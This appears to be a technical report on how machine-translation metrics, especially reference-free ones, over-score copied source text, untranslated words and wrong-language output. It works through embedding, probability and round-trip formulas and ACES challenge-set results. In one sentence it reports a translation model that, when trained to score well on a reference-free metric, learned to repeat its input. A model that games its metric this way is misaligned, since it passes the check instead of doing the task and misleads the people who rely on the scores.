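# Copied and untranslated text in machine-translation evaluation: why learned metrics over-score it and how synthetic corruption is used in training against it

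## How learned metrics judge a translation, and where untranslated output comes from

Machine-translation evaluation measures how well software translates text from one language into another. People can judge translations well, but this takes time and money, so researchers and companies rely heavily on metrics, which are programs that give a translation a numerical score. The leading metrics today are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Their scores match human ratings more closely than those of older formulas, but some also give good scores to untranslated text, such as a copy of the original sentence.

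In this report, the source is the sentence to translate, the candidate is the machine's output, and the reference is a human translation of the source, used for comparison. In an example adapted from *MT-Ranker* (Moosa, Zhang and Yin, 2024), the source is the French sentence "Le chat est sur le tapis", the candidate is "The cat is on the bed", and the reference is "The cat is on the carpet". The candidate is fluent English but has one wrong noun.

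### From word overlap to learned metrics

The best-known metric, BLEU, dates from 2002 and measures how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. The candidate above shares five of its six words with the reference. "The cat is on the rug", a good translation, also shares five of six, and BLEU gives both the same score because it doesn't account for the similar meanings of "rug" and "carpet".

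Moosa and colleagues measure how much this lowers agreement with human judgments. They use data from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly comparisons of translation systems and of metrics. Their tau-like score is the number of candidate pairs that a metric ranks as people did, minus the number it ranks the other way, divided by all pairs, so it runs from -1 to 1. Over seven language pairs with English as the target, BLEU applied to single sentences averaged 0.128, and BERTScore, which compares neural representations of the words instead of the words themselves, averaged 0.182. Both figures are low because single sentences are hard to rank. BLEU does well at ranking whole systems, which is much easier. Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, report that its average correlation with human scores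 was 0.911 on the WMT data of 2019. They argue that surface overlap is a reliable signal when a candidate is grossly wrong, but a poor one for the subtle errors of a good system.

A copied French sentence shares no words with an English reference, so BLEU scores this gross error at or near zero. Nothing in the design of learned metrics guarantees a similarly low score.

Learned metrics are trained on examples, mostly human ratings. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of ratings in common use. In direct assessment (DA), mostly non-expert raters score a translation from 0 to 100. These ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs but are noisy, because raters use the scale differently. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professionals mark each error and its severity, and the marks add up to a penalty from 0 (the best) to 25. MQM ratings are better,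 but they are much more expensive and exist for only a few language pairs.

Google's metric MetricX, for example, is built on mT5, a language model pretrained on about a hundred languages. Its developers join the source, the candidate and the reference into one text, with a label before each, and train the model to output the human rating as a single number. They train it first on DA ratings and then on a mixture dominated by MQM. The trained model predicts a penalty for any new translation. Its predictions are unpredictable for types of bad output that rarely occur among the rated translations, so Juraska and colleagues added artificial examples of several such types to the training data.

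### Doing without references

A reference-based metric compares the candidate translation with a reference, and may also use the source. A reference-free metric takes only the source and the candidate. Much of the literature uses the name "quality estimation" (QE) for the reference-free task. Agrawal and colleagues use "quality estimation" for judging whether one sentence is fit for some use and "reference-free evaluation" for comparing systems over a test set, but the same models are now used for both.

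The case for dropping the reference is largely practical. Good references are expensive, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, so test sets stay small and cover few subjects. A single reference is also an arbitrary choice among many correct translations, and two correct references for the same test set can produce different rankings of the same systems. References are still scarce in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 language pairs from that year's WMT translation task, ten of which had no human reference. In some uses a reference cannot exist, as when a service picks the best of several candidate translations for a sentence a user has just typed and has only that sentence to judge them against.

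References are still useful, however. Kanojia and colleagues cite WMT25 results in which reference-based metrics were among those that agreed best with human judgments. People choose reference-free metrics because they work on text that has no reference translation, and accept some loss of accuracy.

The table lists the metrics that matter for what follows.

| Metric | Input | How it arrives at a score |
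|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | candidate and reference | a neural network trained on a large synthetic set and on human ratings |
| COMET | source, candidate and reference | encodes the three texts separately, combines the results, and predicts a human rating |
| COMETKiwi | source and candidate | the reference-free relative of COMET |
| xCOMET | source and candidate, reference optional | another relative of COMET, which also marks errors in the text and grades their severity |
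| MetricX | candidate with source, reference or both | predicts an MQM-style penalty from 0 to 25 |
| UniTE | candidate with source, reference or both | one model trained on all three combinations at once |
| Prism | candidate with source or reference | the probability that a multilingual translation model assigns to the candidate, with no human ratings involved |
| Language models as judges | usually source and candidate | a general-purpose model answers a prompt that asks for a score, or for the better of two candidates |

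Four of the methods in these rows are in regular use in 2026, along with COMET itself. Kanojia and colleagues score with MetricX-24, COMETKiwi and xCOMET. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, still use the 2022 version of COMET, alongside BLEU. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, combine MetricX-24 and xCOMET with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, as a judge. According to Moosa and colleagues, judges of this kind lagged behind trained metrics on single sentences in 2023, but they have since become common. For example, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) prints the prompt its team used to have a model choose between two candidate translations. None of these set-ups uses BLEURT, UniTE or Prism, which appear mostly in earlier work.

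### Copied, partly untranslated and wrong-language output

When the requested language is English, a copied source repeats the earlier French sentence unchanged: "Le chat est sur le tapis." A partly untranslated output is in English but keeps some source words, unchanged or only lightly adapted: "The cat is on the tapis." A wrong-language output translates the sentence, possibly very well, into a language other than the one requested: "Il gatto è sul tappeto."

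*OLA* (2026), a paper on the language in which chatbots reply, gives two other terms. Translation researchers speak of off-target translation, and language-model researchers speak of language confusion, which can affect a whole response, one sentence or one word. Some outputs fall between the definitions. Liu and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about gymnastics that was meant to be translated into Chinese. One output was in Korean, which is plainly the wrong language. Another reworded the sentence in English, so it was neither a translation nor an exact copy.

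Copied text is harder to judge because some text should stay unchanged in translation. The correct translation of "Édith Piaf chante La Vie en rose" is "Édith Piaf sings La Vie en rose", which changes only one word of seven. Web addresses and product codes also stay the same, as do other names and song titles, so a metric that penalized every source word in a candidate would penalize good translations. ACES is a challenge set, a collection of paired better and worse translations built to test for one kind of error at a time. According to Moosa and colleagues, it therefore has separate categories for untranslated text, text that a system should not translate, and text in the wrong language.

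Simple counting rules have the same problem. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, label a sentence a copy if at least half of the distinct words in the sentence and its source combined appear in both, ignoring punctuation and numbers. The Piaf sentence and its translation share six words out of eight, so the rule labels a correct translation a copy. "The cat is on the tapis" shares only one word out of nine with its source, so the rule misses the untranslated word. The rule works well enough for finding whole copied lines in a large corpus, which was Ott and colleagues' purpose, but it is of little use for finding single copied words.

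### Copied lines in training data

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, many of which developers collect from multilingual websites. These sites are often only partly translated. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, read 200 German–English pairs from Paracrawl, a large web-crawled collection. In 4% of them the two sides were identical. In another 23% at least one side was in the wrong language, and only 23% had no problems.

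They then tested how such material affects a system by adding German sentences paired with themselves to a clean German–English corpus. Adding copies equal to 5% of the corpus cut the neural system's BLEU score from 27.2 to 17.6. At 20%, the system returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged. It also copied some sentences only in part. At 10%, more than half of the outputs needed fewer edits to match the German source than to match the English reference. An older statistical system trained on the same data lost little until the copies equalled the clean corpus in size, and even then its score fell by only 2.9 points.

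German–French pairs did far less damage. When the training data contained as many of them as clean pairs, 6.7% of the outputs were in French, nearly always as whole sentences. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute the low figure to subject matter, since the clean corpus was closer to the test sentences than the French material was.

Ott and colleagues found that copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard WMT collections. Their English–French system produced copies for 2.6% of sentences when it took the most likely next word at every step, and for 3.5% when it used beam search, keeping 20 partial translations in play and choosing the most probable at the end. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) sets out the arithmetic that explains why a few copies can have so large an effect. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 1% of its training targets are copies. It gives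 the copy a probability of 0.01 and spreads the other 0.99 over all the acceptable translations. If there are N equally likely translations, each gets 0.99/N, which is less than 0.01 once N reaches 100. The copy is then the single most probable output, even though the translations together are 99 times as probable.

In practice the search usually misses the copied output, because the first copied word has a low probability. Ott and colleagues measured the probabilities at each position and found that after about three copied words, further copying was almost certain. A wide search keeps the unlikely beginning as a candidate long enough to reach that point. This explains why a more thorough search made translations worse, which had puzzled researchers.

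These experiments used small systems of a design no longer in use, and developers now filter copies out of their data. Whole copies seem to be rare in current systems. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate up to 3,277 WMT26 documents each, under several prompts, and classified the unusable outputs. Source copies were not the main fault in any of the 26 runs. But copying can return when developers train a model to score well on a reference-free metric. Liu and colleagues report one such model that ended up repeating its input.

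### Weakly supported languages and language models that switch

Current systems do sometimes write in the wrong language, mainly when they had little text to learn from in the right one. In Kanojia and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced almost no output in the wrong script. HY-MT1.5, a dedicated translation model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 375 documents in the wrong script, all of them translations into Armenian or Kazakh. The test had 198 documents for each of these languages, so the model failed on about 95% of them. EuroLLM-22B wrote 50 documents in the wrong script with the organisers' plain prompt and 453 with a prompt that asked for an analysis in English first, so the problem depends partly on the prompt. Counting by script can also miss cases, because some languages share a script, as Russian and Kazakh do with Cyrillic. When the team ran a language identifier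 over a selection of the outputs, they found mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, each of which has a neighbour with far more training data.

Qian and Scherrer made a broader count, covering 22 language pairs with 3,000 sentences each. With their best prompt, the share of output in the wrong language ranged from 0.37% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in chat mode to 14.23% for a small Gemma model, and eight of the thirteen configurations stayed below 1%. With a bare prompt containing only the source and the names of the two languages, the rate for Gemma 3 27B was 31.82%, compared with 0.46% with the best prompt. Some of that difference probably comes from English commentary around a sound translation, since the same model added explanations to 97% of its answers. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that, for Czech–Ukrainian,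 the translation model TowerInstruct tended to answer in other languages even when the prompt had nothing wrong with it.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can switch language at any token. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examines the points where Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, was liable to switch. A foreign token was the model's first choice 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among its top three choices 99% of the time.

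A mid-sentence switch of this kind leaves the output partly untranslated, and there are no good figures for how often this happens. Qian and Scherrer's identifier assigns one language to a whole output, so it counts an English sentence with a single French noun as English. In preliminary experiments by Liu and colleagues, GlotLID, which identifies more than 1,600 languages, did not reliably detect mixed-language translations either, so they had to add a second tool that looks for foreign segments inside the text.

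## Why a copy of the source can receive a high score

Most reference-free metrics are not given the target language. The Italian sentence "Il gatto è sul tappeto" is a very good translation of "Le chat est sur le tapis" for a user who asked for Italian, but useless for one who asked for English. Such a metric receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same score, however its developers trained it.

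A copied source is easier to recognize, at least in principle. Apart from names, titles and the like, a candidate that repeats the whole source is not a translation into any language. But a metric will give it a low score only if the metric's formula or training penalizes copying. In some designs, copying instead raises the score to its maximum.

### Similarity between embeddings

The simplest reference-free metrics measure how close the two texts are in meaning. They use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding). Ideally, a multilingual encoder gives a French sentence and its English translation nearly the same vector. The usual measure of closeness between a source vector s and a candidate vector c is the cosine of the angle between them:

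cos(s, c) = (s · c) / (‖s‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors keeps the result from going above 1. A copy reaches 1 because the same text produces the same vector. This holds for good and bad encoders alike, as long as the encoder processes both texts in the same way. Most do, because most large multilingual models take no language identifier as input, as Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*.

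Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the effect. In this invented example, the first two numbers stand for meaning and the third for language, with 1 for French and −1 for English. Italian gets 0.5, on the assumption that the encoder places it near French. The source vector is (4, 3, 1).

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with the source | Cosine without the language number |
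|---|---|---|---|
| "Le chat est sur le tapis" (copy) | (4, 3, 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "Il gatto è sul tappeto" (wrong language) | (4, 3, 0.5) | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| "The cat is on the carpet" (good translation) | (4, 3, −1) | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| "The cat is on the bed" (wrong noun) | (3, 4, −1) | 0.885 | 0.960 |

The cosine ranks the good translation above the one with the wrong noun, which is why such metrics can work on ordinary candidates. But it ranks the copy highest, because every real translation loses some similarity to the source by being in a different language. In the last column, the encoder ignores language completely, and the copy and the good translation tie. Better encoders can therefore shrink the copy's lead, but they cannot move it below a good translation.

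Other metrics compare texts word by word. BERTScore, when it uses a multilingual encoder and the source in place of a reference, finds the most similar source word for each candidate word, and vice versa. It averages the similarities in each direction and combines the two averages. According to Agrawal and colleagues, YiSi-2 works in much the same way. If the candidate is a copy of the source, every word has an identical match, so both averages are 1. Leaving a single word untranslated can also raise the score. In "The cat is on the tapis", "tapis" probably matches the French source word more closely than "carpet" would.

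XMoverScore measures distance instead of similarity:

D(s, c) = min Σ C(i, j) · F(i, j)

C(i, j) is the distance between the vectors of source word i and candidate word j, and F(i, j) is the share of weight that moves from i to j. The metric is the smallest possible sum of C(i, j) × F(i, j) when all the weight moves from the source words to the candidate words. In a copy, each source word's weight can move to the identical candidate word, at a distance of 0. If the words have the same weights in the source and the copy, the sum is 0, and no translation can have a smaller one.

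### What realignment and a language model repair

*On the Limitations of Cross-lingual Encoders* (Zhao, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) introduced XMoverScore and tested it alongside a cosine metric. The two main encoders were M-BERT, trained on separate texts in more than 100 languages without translated pairs, and LASER, trained on translated pairs in 93 languages. On seven language pairs from WMT 2017, all with English as the target, the basic M-BERT metric had an average correlation of 34.0 with human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. The LASER cosine metric reached 41.1, and BLEU, which uses a reference translation, reached 48.1.

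Part of the problem was that a text and its translation often had quite different vectors, especially in M-BERT. The other part was that the metrics scored literal translations too highly. One of the team translated 50 German sentences into English word by word, leaving the verbs in their German positions, and both metrics scored these versions higher than the human translations. Word order did affect the scores, since random shuffles of the human translations scored lower than the human translations themselves. But rearranging the words of a human translation into German order hardly changed its score.

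For a larger test, Zhao and colleagues translated each source word separately with Google Translate. This produced phrases such as "This from slowness embossed lifestyle". The LASER metric still scored these word-by-word translations above the human ones for 70.2% of the Czech sentences, 65.7% of the German and 53.9% of the Finnish.

A copy keeps the source's word order, as a word-by-word translation does, and also keeps its words. Zhao and colleagues tested literal translations rather than copies, but the score of a copy under the unmodified metrics follows from the metrics' formulas.

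They tried two ways of realigning the vectors. The first finds the direction in which the vectors of translated pairs typically differ and removes that component from every vector. In the example above, this deletes the language number and gives the copy the same score as the good translation. The second learns a matrix that moves source vectors onto the vectors of their translations. This should also lower the scores of copies, because the matrix changes the source vector but not the candidate vector, since the candidate should already be in English. In the example, the source becomes (4, 3, −1). The good translation then scores 1, the translation with the wrong noun 0.962, and the copy only 0.923, because it still has a French vector. How far this happens with real encoders is an open question, since it depends on how much of the difference between languages the matrix captures.

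The matrix raised the correlation of the basic M-BERT metric from 34.0 to 44.2. It did not raise LASER's average correlation, presumably because LASER's training on translated pairs had already aligned the languages fairly well. The matrix also reduced the bias toward literal translation but did not remove it. A version of the M-BERT metric that compares pairs of words still scored the word-by-word translation higher for 44.6% of the Czech sentences, down from 61.8%.

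Zhao and colleagues got a much larger improvement by adding the score of an English GPT model, with a weight of 0.1, to measure how natural the candidate is as English. The share for Czech fell to 7.3%, and the average correlation rose to 53.8, above BLEU's. The language model also supplies the missing information about the target language, since it should assign a very low probability to a French sentence and a somewhat low one to an English sentence with one French noun. But Zhao and colleagues chose the weight after initial tests on one language pair, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the language model's penalty outweighs a copy's perfect similarity.

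### The probability of generating the candidate

For each token of the candidate, Prism's translation model computes how probable that token is, given the input sentence and the tokens before it. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, average the logarithms of these probabilities over the T tokens of the candidate:

H(c | s) = (1/T) Σ log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_(t−1), s)

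The score H is 0 if the model is certain of every token and becomes more negative as the tokens become less probable. The reference-free version of Prism is H(candidate | source). The reference-based version is ½ H(candidate | reference) + ½ H(reference | candidate).

For the reference-based version, Thompson and Post wanted a model that gives a very high probability to a copy of its input, because they argue that the best possible candidate matches the reference exactly. Ordinary paraphrasing models are unsuitable because they are trained to change the wording. A multilingual translation model worked well when they had it "translate" from English into English, although its training data contained no such pairs.

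For the same English sentences, the model's own output had an average log-probability of −0.225 per token, an exact copy −0.303, and a high-quality human paraphrase −2.187. These averages correspond to typical probabilities per token of about 80%, 74% and 11%.

This readiness to copy would be a fault when the input is the source, but Prism has a safeguard that the embedding metrics lack. Every target sentence in its training data begins with a tag for its language, and the metric places the tag of the requested language before the candidate. Italian words should be improbable after an English tag, so Prism can give the same Italian sentence different scores depending on whether the user asked for Italian or English.

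Thompson and Post also filtered copies out of the training data by removing sentence pairs in which the two sides shared more than 60% of their three-token sequences or 40% of their four-token sequences. These limits still allowed shared names and numbers. As a result, the model saw few examples of copied text following the wrong language tag.

The safeguard could still weaken in the course of a sentence. If Prism's model, like those of Ott and colleagues, became almost certain to continue copying after a few words, only the first tokens of a copy would have low probabilities, and the average would hide much of their effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first three copied tokens have log-probabilities of −7 and the rest −0.1. A copy of 10 tokens then averages −2.17, but a copy of 40 tokens averages −0.62, close to the −0.57 of a fluent English paraphrase among Thompson and Post's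 examples. If every French token remained improbable, the average would stay near −7.

The available evidence suggests that the tag works. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of metrics, including Prism with the source as input, and listed those that gave copies at least as high an average score as human-written text. Prism is not on the list. The main translation data were German–English, so the result provides little evidence about other languages.

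Their summarization results show that copies can score high when the input and output are in the same language, so that no language tag prevents it. One version of a metric called BARTScore measures the average log-probability of an English summary, given the English article. Human summaries scored −1.376, and complete copies of the articles scored higher, at −0.368. When He and colleagues summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the copies scored −166.25, well below the summaries at −82.95. Summing is not a general solution, because it favours summaries that are too short.

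Thompson and Post also tried the reverse probability, H(source | candidate), but left it out of the reference-free version because it added no useful information about quality. Including it would probably have raised the scores of copies. When the candidate is a copy of a French source, the reverse probability is that of the French text given the same French text, and the model's probabilities should be highest in that case.

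The lower the probability the model assigns to an untranslated word, the more that word lowers the score. In one of Thompson and Post's examples, the candidate has "Berlin" where the reference has "Madrid". That token has a log-probability of −10.34 and lowers the sentence's average from −0.13 to −1.06. "Tapis" in an English sentence might lower the average as much, or it might lower it less, because translation models learn to copy some source words unchanged, mainly names.

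### Scores learned from human ratings

COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET, has no fixed formula for similarity. It starts from separate vectors for the source and the candidate, s and c, and COMET's public code joins four items into one long vector:

[c ; s ; c ⊙ s ; |c − s|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors element by element, and |c − s| contains the absolute differences between them. A small neural network trained on human ratings turns the long vector into a score.

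In the earlier example, the differences are (0, 0, 2) for the good translation, (1, 1, 2) for the one with the wrong noun and (0, 0, 0) for the copy. The network can learn from human ratings that small differences in the first two positions go with good translations. It learns little about the third position, because the value there is 2 for every English translation of a French sentence and copies are rare among the rated candidates. The network still produces a score when the third value is 0, but the ratings have not determined what that score should be. Since the copy's other two differences are as small as they can be, a high score is likely.

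This explanation is partly conjecture, because real encoders do not keep language and meaning in separate positions. But it fits what He and colleagues found. They took 1,000 German sentences from WMT 2021, each with two human translations into English, and used one translation as the candidate and the other as the reference. COMET-QE gave the human translations an average score of 0.114 and copies of the German source 0.126. On paragraphs from Chinese TED talks, the human translations scored 0.062 and the copies 0.073, so even Chinese characters in place of English text brought no penalty. He and colleagues attribute the failure to COMET-QE's multilingual encoder and the lack of any check on the candidate's language, but they did not test this explanation separately.

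Training on many language pairs does not solve the problem. The same network scores translations into French and out of French, so it cannot learn to give every French candidate a low score. It could learn to give low scores to candidates in the source language, but it would need enough examples of such candidates with low ratings.

Trained metrics do respond to the errors that commonly occur in rated translations. *The Inside Story* (2023) traces COMET's scores back to individual tokens and reports that, in its examples, the highlighted tokens included all the translation errors, along with some correct text. This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but a copied sentence contains no mistranslated word to highlight.

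COMETKiwi and UniTE join the candidate and the source into one sequence before encoding them, so the encoder can compare their words directly. Because there are no separate vectors that coincide for a copy, the formula forces neither a high score nor a low one. The encoder should easily detect that one half of its input repeats the other, but whether detection leads to a low score depends on the training data, as it does for COMET-QE. The same is true of MetricX without a reference, since the labels in its input distinguish the source from the candidate but do not specify the target language. When a general-purpose language model acts as the judge, the prompt can specify it.

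### Translating there and back

Round-trip evaluation avoids references in another way. One system translates a sentence a from language A into language B, another translates the result back into A, and a metric M compares the outcome with the original. For N sentences the score is:

RT = (1/N) Σ M(back(forward(a)), a)

M can be an ordinary reference-based metric such as BLEU, because the original sentence serves as the reference. A system that returns its input unchanged in both directions therefore gets a perfect score.

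Copying single words gives a smaller advantage of the same kind. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an English–German system that left "reclassified" and "Biotech" in English. Both words were unchanged after the translation back into English. A better system translated "Biotech" into German and got "Biotechnology" back, a correct word that did not match the original. The worse system scored higher on the round trip, but lower when a metric compared the German text with a German reference.

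Zhuo and colleagues argue that this explains why researchers in the 2000s found that round-trip scores did not reflect the quality of the forward translation, a finding that led most of them to give up on the method. The systems of that time usually copied words they did not know. Zhuo and colleagues built statistical systems of this kind for six language pairs and ran each with unknown words either copied or dropped. The rank correlation between round-trip and forward scores was negative for five of the six pairs with copying and positive for all six without it. For English–French, it rose from −0.40 to 1.00 when copying was removed. The test involved few systems, so the exact values mean little, but the consistent change of sign is good evidence that copying caused much of the earlier failure.

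Neural systems copy less than statistical ones. In the German–English comparison, the statistical system copied 17.39% of the words in a sentence on average, and a neural system copied 9.28%, mostly proper nouns that are the same in both languages. Round-trip scores are informative for systems that copy this little. A simple regression on round-trip BLEU scores predicted forward BLEU scores with a correlation of 0.94 when it was tested on the translation model that supplied its training data. Adding round-trip scores to a COMET-QE model also slightly improved its agreement with human ratings for English–German, from 42.71 to 44.23. This combination should offer no protection against copies, because both COMET-QE and round-trip scoring can give them high scores.

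To make the method harder to game, Zhuo and colleagues propose a cross-check between systems, which they call X-Check. It combines each forward system with the backward systems of all the competitors:

S(i) = (1/M) Σ f(back_j(forward_i(x)), x)

Here i is the forward system under evaluation, j runs over the M backward systems, x is the source text, and f is the regression that predicts a forward score from a round-trip score. A system can no longer score well just because its own backward half undoes what its forward half did.

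The tests simulated competitions with three to five honest neural systems and one or two statistical systems that copied unknown words. When each system translated its own output back into the source language, the scores identified a single copying system in half the cases or fewer, and never identified a pair. X-Check identified the copying systems in every case. With three honest systems and two copying ones, it raised the rank correlation with the true order from −0.15 to 0.55. When no system copied, X-Check helped less consistently, and with five honest systems the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.42.

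The copying systems in this test left some words untranslated, and whole copies may be harder to catch. If a forward system returns the English source unchanged, every backward system has to produce English from English. Thompson and Post found that when Prism's multilingual model did this, its output scored 82.8 BLEU against the input. Honest backward systems that behaved similarly would return the copy almost intact, and its score would stay high under X-Check too. Other translation models may not do this, particularly if they also take a tag for the source language.

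### What a reference adds

A reference gives the metric an example of the right language. In the three-number example, the reference "The cat is on the carpet" has the vector (4, 3, −1). An identical candidate has a cosine of 1 with it, "The cat is on the bed" has 0.962, and the copied French source has 0.923, so the copy now ranks last. The distance between French and English vectors helped the copy when candidates were compared with the source, but now it lowers the copy's score.

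He and colleagues found that, on the same WMT sentences, COMET with a reference gave human translations an average score of 0.531 and copies −0.079, whereas COMET-QE had scored the copies slightly higher than the human translations. COMET also receives the source, which a copy matches perfectly, but in this test the copy's poor match with the reference had more effect on the score.

That result bears on a current debate about how metrics should use the source. Moghe and colleagues find that most metrics make little use of it, and they recommend giving it more attention. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that a translation's faithfulness should be judged against the source. It proposes testing metrics that receive both a source and a reference by keeping a good translation fixed, replacing first the source and then the reference with an unsuitable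 one, and comparing how much each change lowers the score. The argument is sound for meaning, since a reference is only one possible translation. But a metric that gave more weight to similarity with the source, without checking that the output is in the target language, would probably give copies higher scores.

The protection is also weaker than it appears from the COMET figures. For an embedding metric, it depends on the encoder giving different vectors to sentences that have the same meaning but are in different languages. Without the language number in the example, the copied French sentence and the English reference would have the same vector, and the copy would score 1. As encoders become more language-neutral, these metrics therefore get better at comparing meaning but worse at detecting that a candidate is in the wrong language.

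Prism with a reference has a different weakness. Half of its score is H(reference | candidate). If the candidate is a copy of the French source, this half is the probability of the English reference given the French source, which is the same quantity reference-free Prism would compute if it scored the reference as a translation. A good reference should score well on this, so only the other half, the probability of the French copy given the English reference, can penalize the copy.

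How well a reference-based metric detects a single untranslated word depends heavily on the wording of the reference. Moghe and colleagues give a French-to-German example in which a system translated the phrase for dubbing actors as "Amateur-Doubling-Schauspielern", while the reference has "Amateursynchronsprecher". A metric can easily rank a good translation above the faulty one if the good translation uses the same word as the reference, but a good translation with a synonym also differs from the reference. In the synonym case, the ranking accuracy of reference-based metrics drops by 0.44 on average on a correlation scale, according to *ACES* (2022), while that of reference-free metrics hardly changes.

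Closely related languages are a further difficulty. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that COMET, even with a reference, penalizes a translation in the wrong language much less when that language resembles the right one. Some translations in the wrong language scored far higher than random sentences in the right language. The likely reason is that related languages share many words and word pieces, so the encoder gives their sentences similar vectors. This suspicion led Moghe and colleagues to build a test with pairs such as a correct Catalan translation where the user wanted Spanish.

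The same should apply to copies when the source and target languages are related. If a system leaves a Catalan sentence unchanged instead of translating it into Spanish, the output matches the source perfectly and may also be close to the Spanish reference. A reference would then give much less protection against a high score than it did in He and colleagues' test with German and English.

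## Testing metrics on copied and partly untranslated sentences

The evidence against some metrics so far comes from their formulas and from experiments in a few language pairs. ACES, the challenge set mentioned earlier, allows a broader check. A team from the universities of Zurich and Edinburgh built it for the 2022 WMT metrics competition. It contains 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of error, which the team calls phenomena and groups into ten categories. The journal version by Moghe and colleagues, published in March 2025, gives results for 47 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 competitions. Researchers still use ACES, for example in *LocQE* (2026), a paper on judging translations of software and product texts.

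### How ACES builds its pairs

Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect translation. A metric passes if it scores the good translation above the incorrect one. The test is the same for reference-free metrics, except that they don't use the reference.

A "good" translation only has to be better than the incorrect one in the respect being tested. One example tests whether metrics notice that a system has translated "dragonflies" into German too literally. The good translation has the right German word but leaves "Mayflies" in English. The incorrect translation also leaves "Mayflies" in English, so the comparison is still fair.

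Three of the 68 ACES tests cover untranslated text, with 1,300 examples in total. In the copy-source test, the incorrect translation is the source sentence itself. The test covers 19 language pairs, 14 of which translate into English from languages such as Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The rest include Japanese–Korean and Polish–Marathi. The original *ACES* paper reports that weak Swahili–English systems returned mostly source text, sometimes the whole sentence. The languages in each pair are dissimilar, so the test doesn't show how metrics score copying between similar languages, such as a Catalan sentence left unchanged in place of a Spanish translation.

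The other two tests use real errors. The team read machine translations of a standard test set and looked for words that a system had left in the source language or had only adapted to look like the target language. In the French–German example about dubbing actors, the system had turned "doublage" into "Doubling". The team corrected this word in two ways and left the rest of the sentence as it was:

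| Text | Wording for "amateur dubbing actors" |
|---|---|
| Reference | Amateursynchronsprecher |
| Good translation in the untranslated-vs-ref-word test | Amateursynchronsprechern |
| Good translation in the untranslated-vs-synonym test | Amateur-Synchron-Schauspielern |
| Incorrect translation in both tests | Amateur-Doubling-Schauspielern |

For reference-based metrics, the synonym test is the harder of the two.

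A separate do-not-translate category checks for the opposite mistake, translating text that should stay in English. Its 100 English–German examples contain such text, mainly song titles. In one example, the correct translation keeps "The Toxic Waltz", and the incorrect one has "Der Toxische Walzer".

### From pairs to a score

ACES uses the tau-like score introduced earlier and counts ties as errors:

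τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

A pair is concordant if the metric scores the good translation higher, and discordant otherwise. A pair would therefore be discordant if a similarity metric gave a copy and a perfect translation the same score.

Because every pair is either concordant or discordant, the score converts directly into the share of pairs that the metric ranks correctly:

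share correct = (1 + τ) / 2

Suppose a metric ranks 600 of 1,000 pairs correctly, ranks 300 wrongly, and gives equal scores in the other 100. Ties count as wrong, so τ is (600 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.2, and the share correct is 60%. *LocQE* reports the share correct for its ACES results and calls it preference accuracy.

The score for a category is the average of its test scores, so each of the three untranslated tests counts for a third, however many examples it has. (Moghe and colleagues describe averaging over examples, but their untranslated figures for 2022 match the original paper's for 22 of 24 metrics, so the method seems to be the same.) A metric could therefore fail on every copied sentence and still get a respectable category score of 0.33, or 67% correct, if it ranked every word-level pair correctly.

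### Results on untranslated text

The table gives results for a selection of metrics. The first three use a reference and the others do not.

| Metric | Year | Untranslated (τ) | Share correct | Do not translate (τ) | Wrong language (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 2022 | 0.781 | 89% | 0.960 | 0.691 |
| BERTScore | 2022 | 0.767 | 88% | 0.960 | 0.563 |
| COMET-22 | 2022 | 0.536 | 77% | 0.900 | −0.318 |
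| MS-COMET-QE-22 | 2022 | 0.388 | 69% | 0.240 | −0.197 |
| COMETKiwi | 2022 | 0.230 | 62% | 0.780 | −0.359 |
| COMET-QE | 2022 | 0.135 | 57% | 0.120 | −0.505 |
| Cross-QE | 2022 | −0.094 | 45% | 0.320 | −0.374 |
| KG-BERTScore | 2022 | −0.456 | 27% | 0.760 | 0.306 |
| UniTE-src | 2022 | −0.615 | 19% | 0.860 | −0.417 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 2023 | 0.414 | 71% | 0.320 | −0.537 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 2023 | 0.379 | 69% | 0.460 | −0.702 |
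| XLsimQE | 2023 | −0.694 | 15% | 0.940 | 0.307 |

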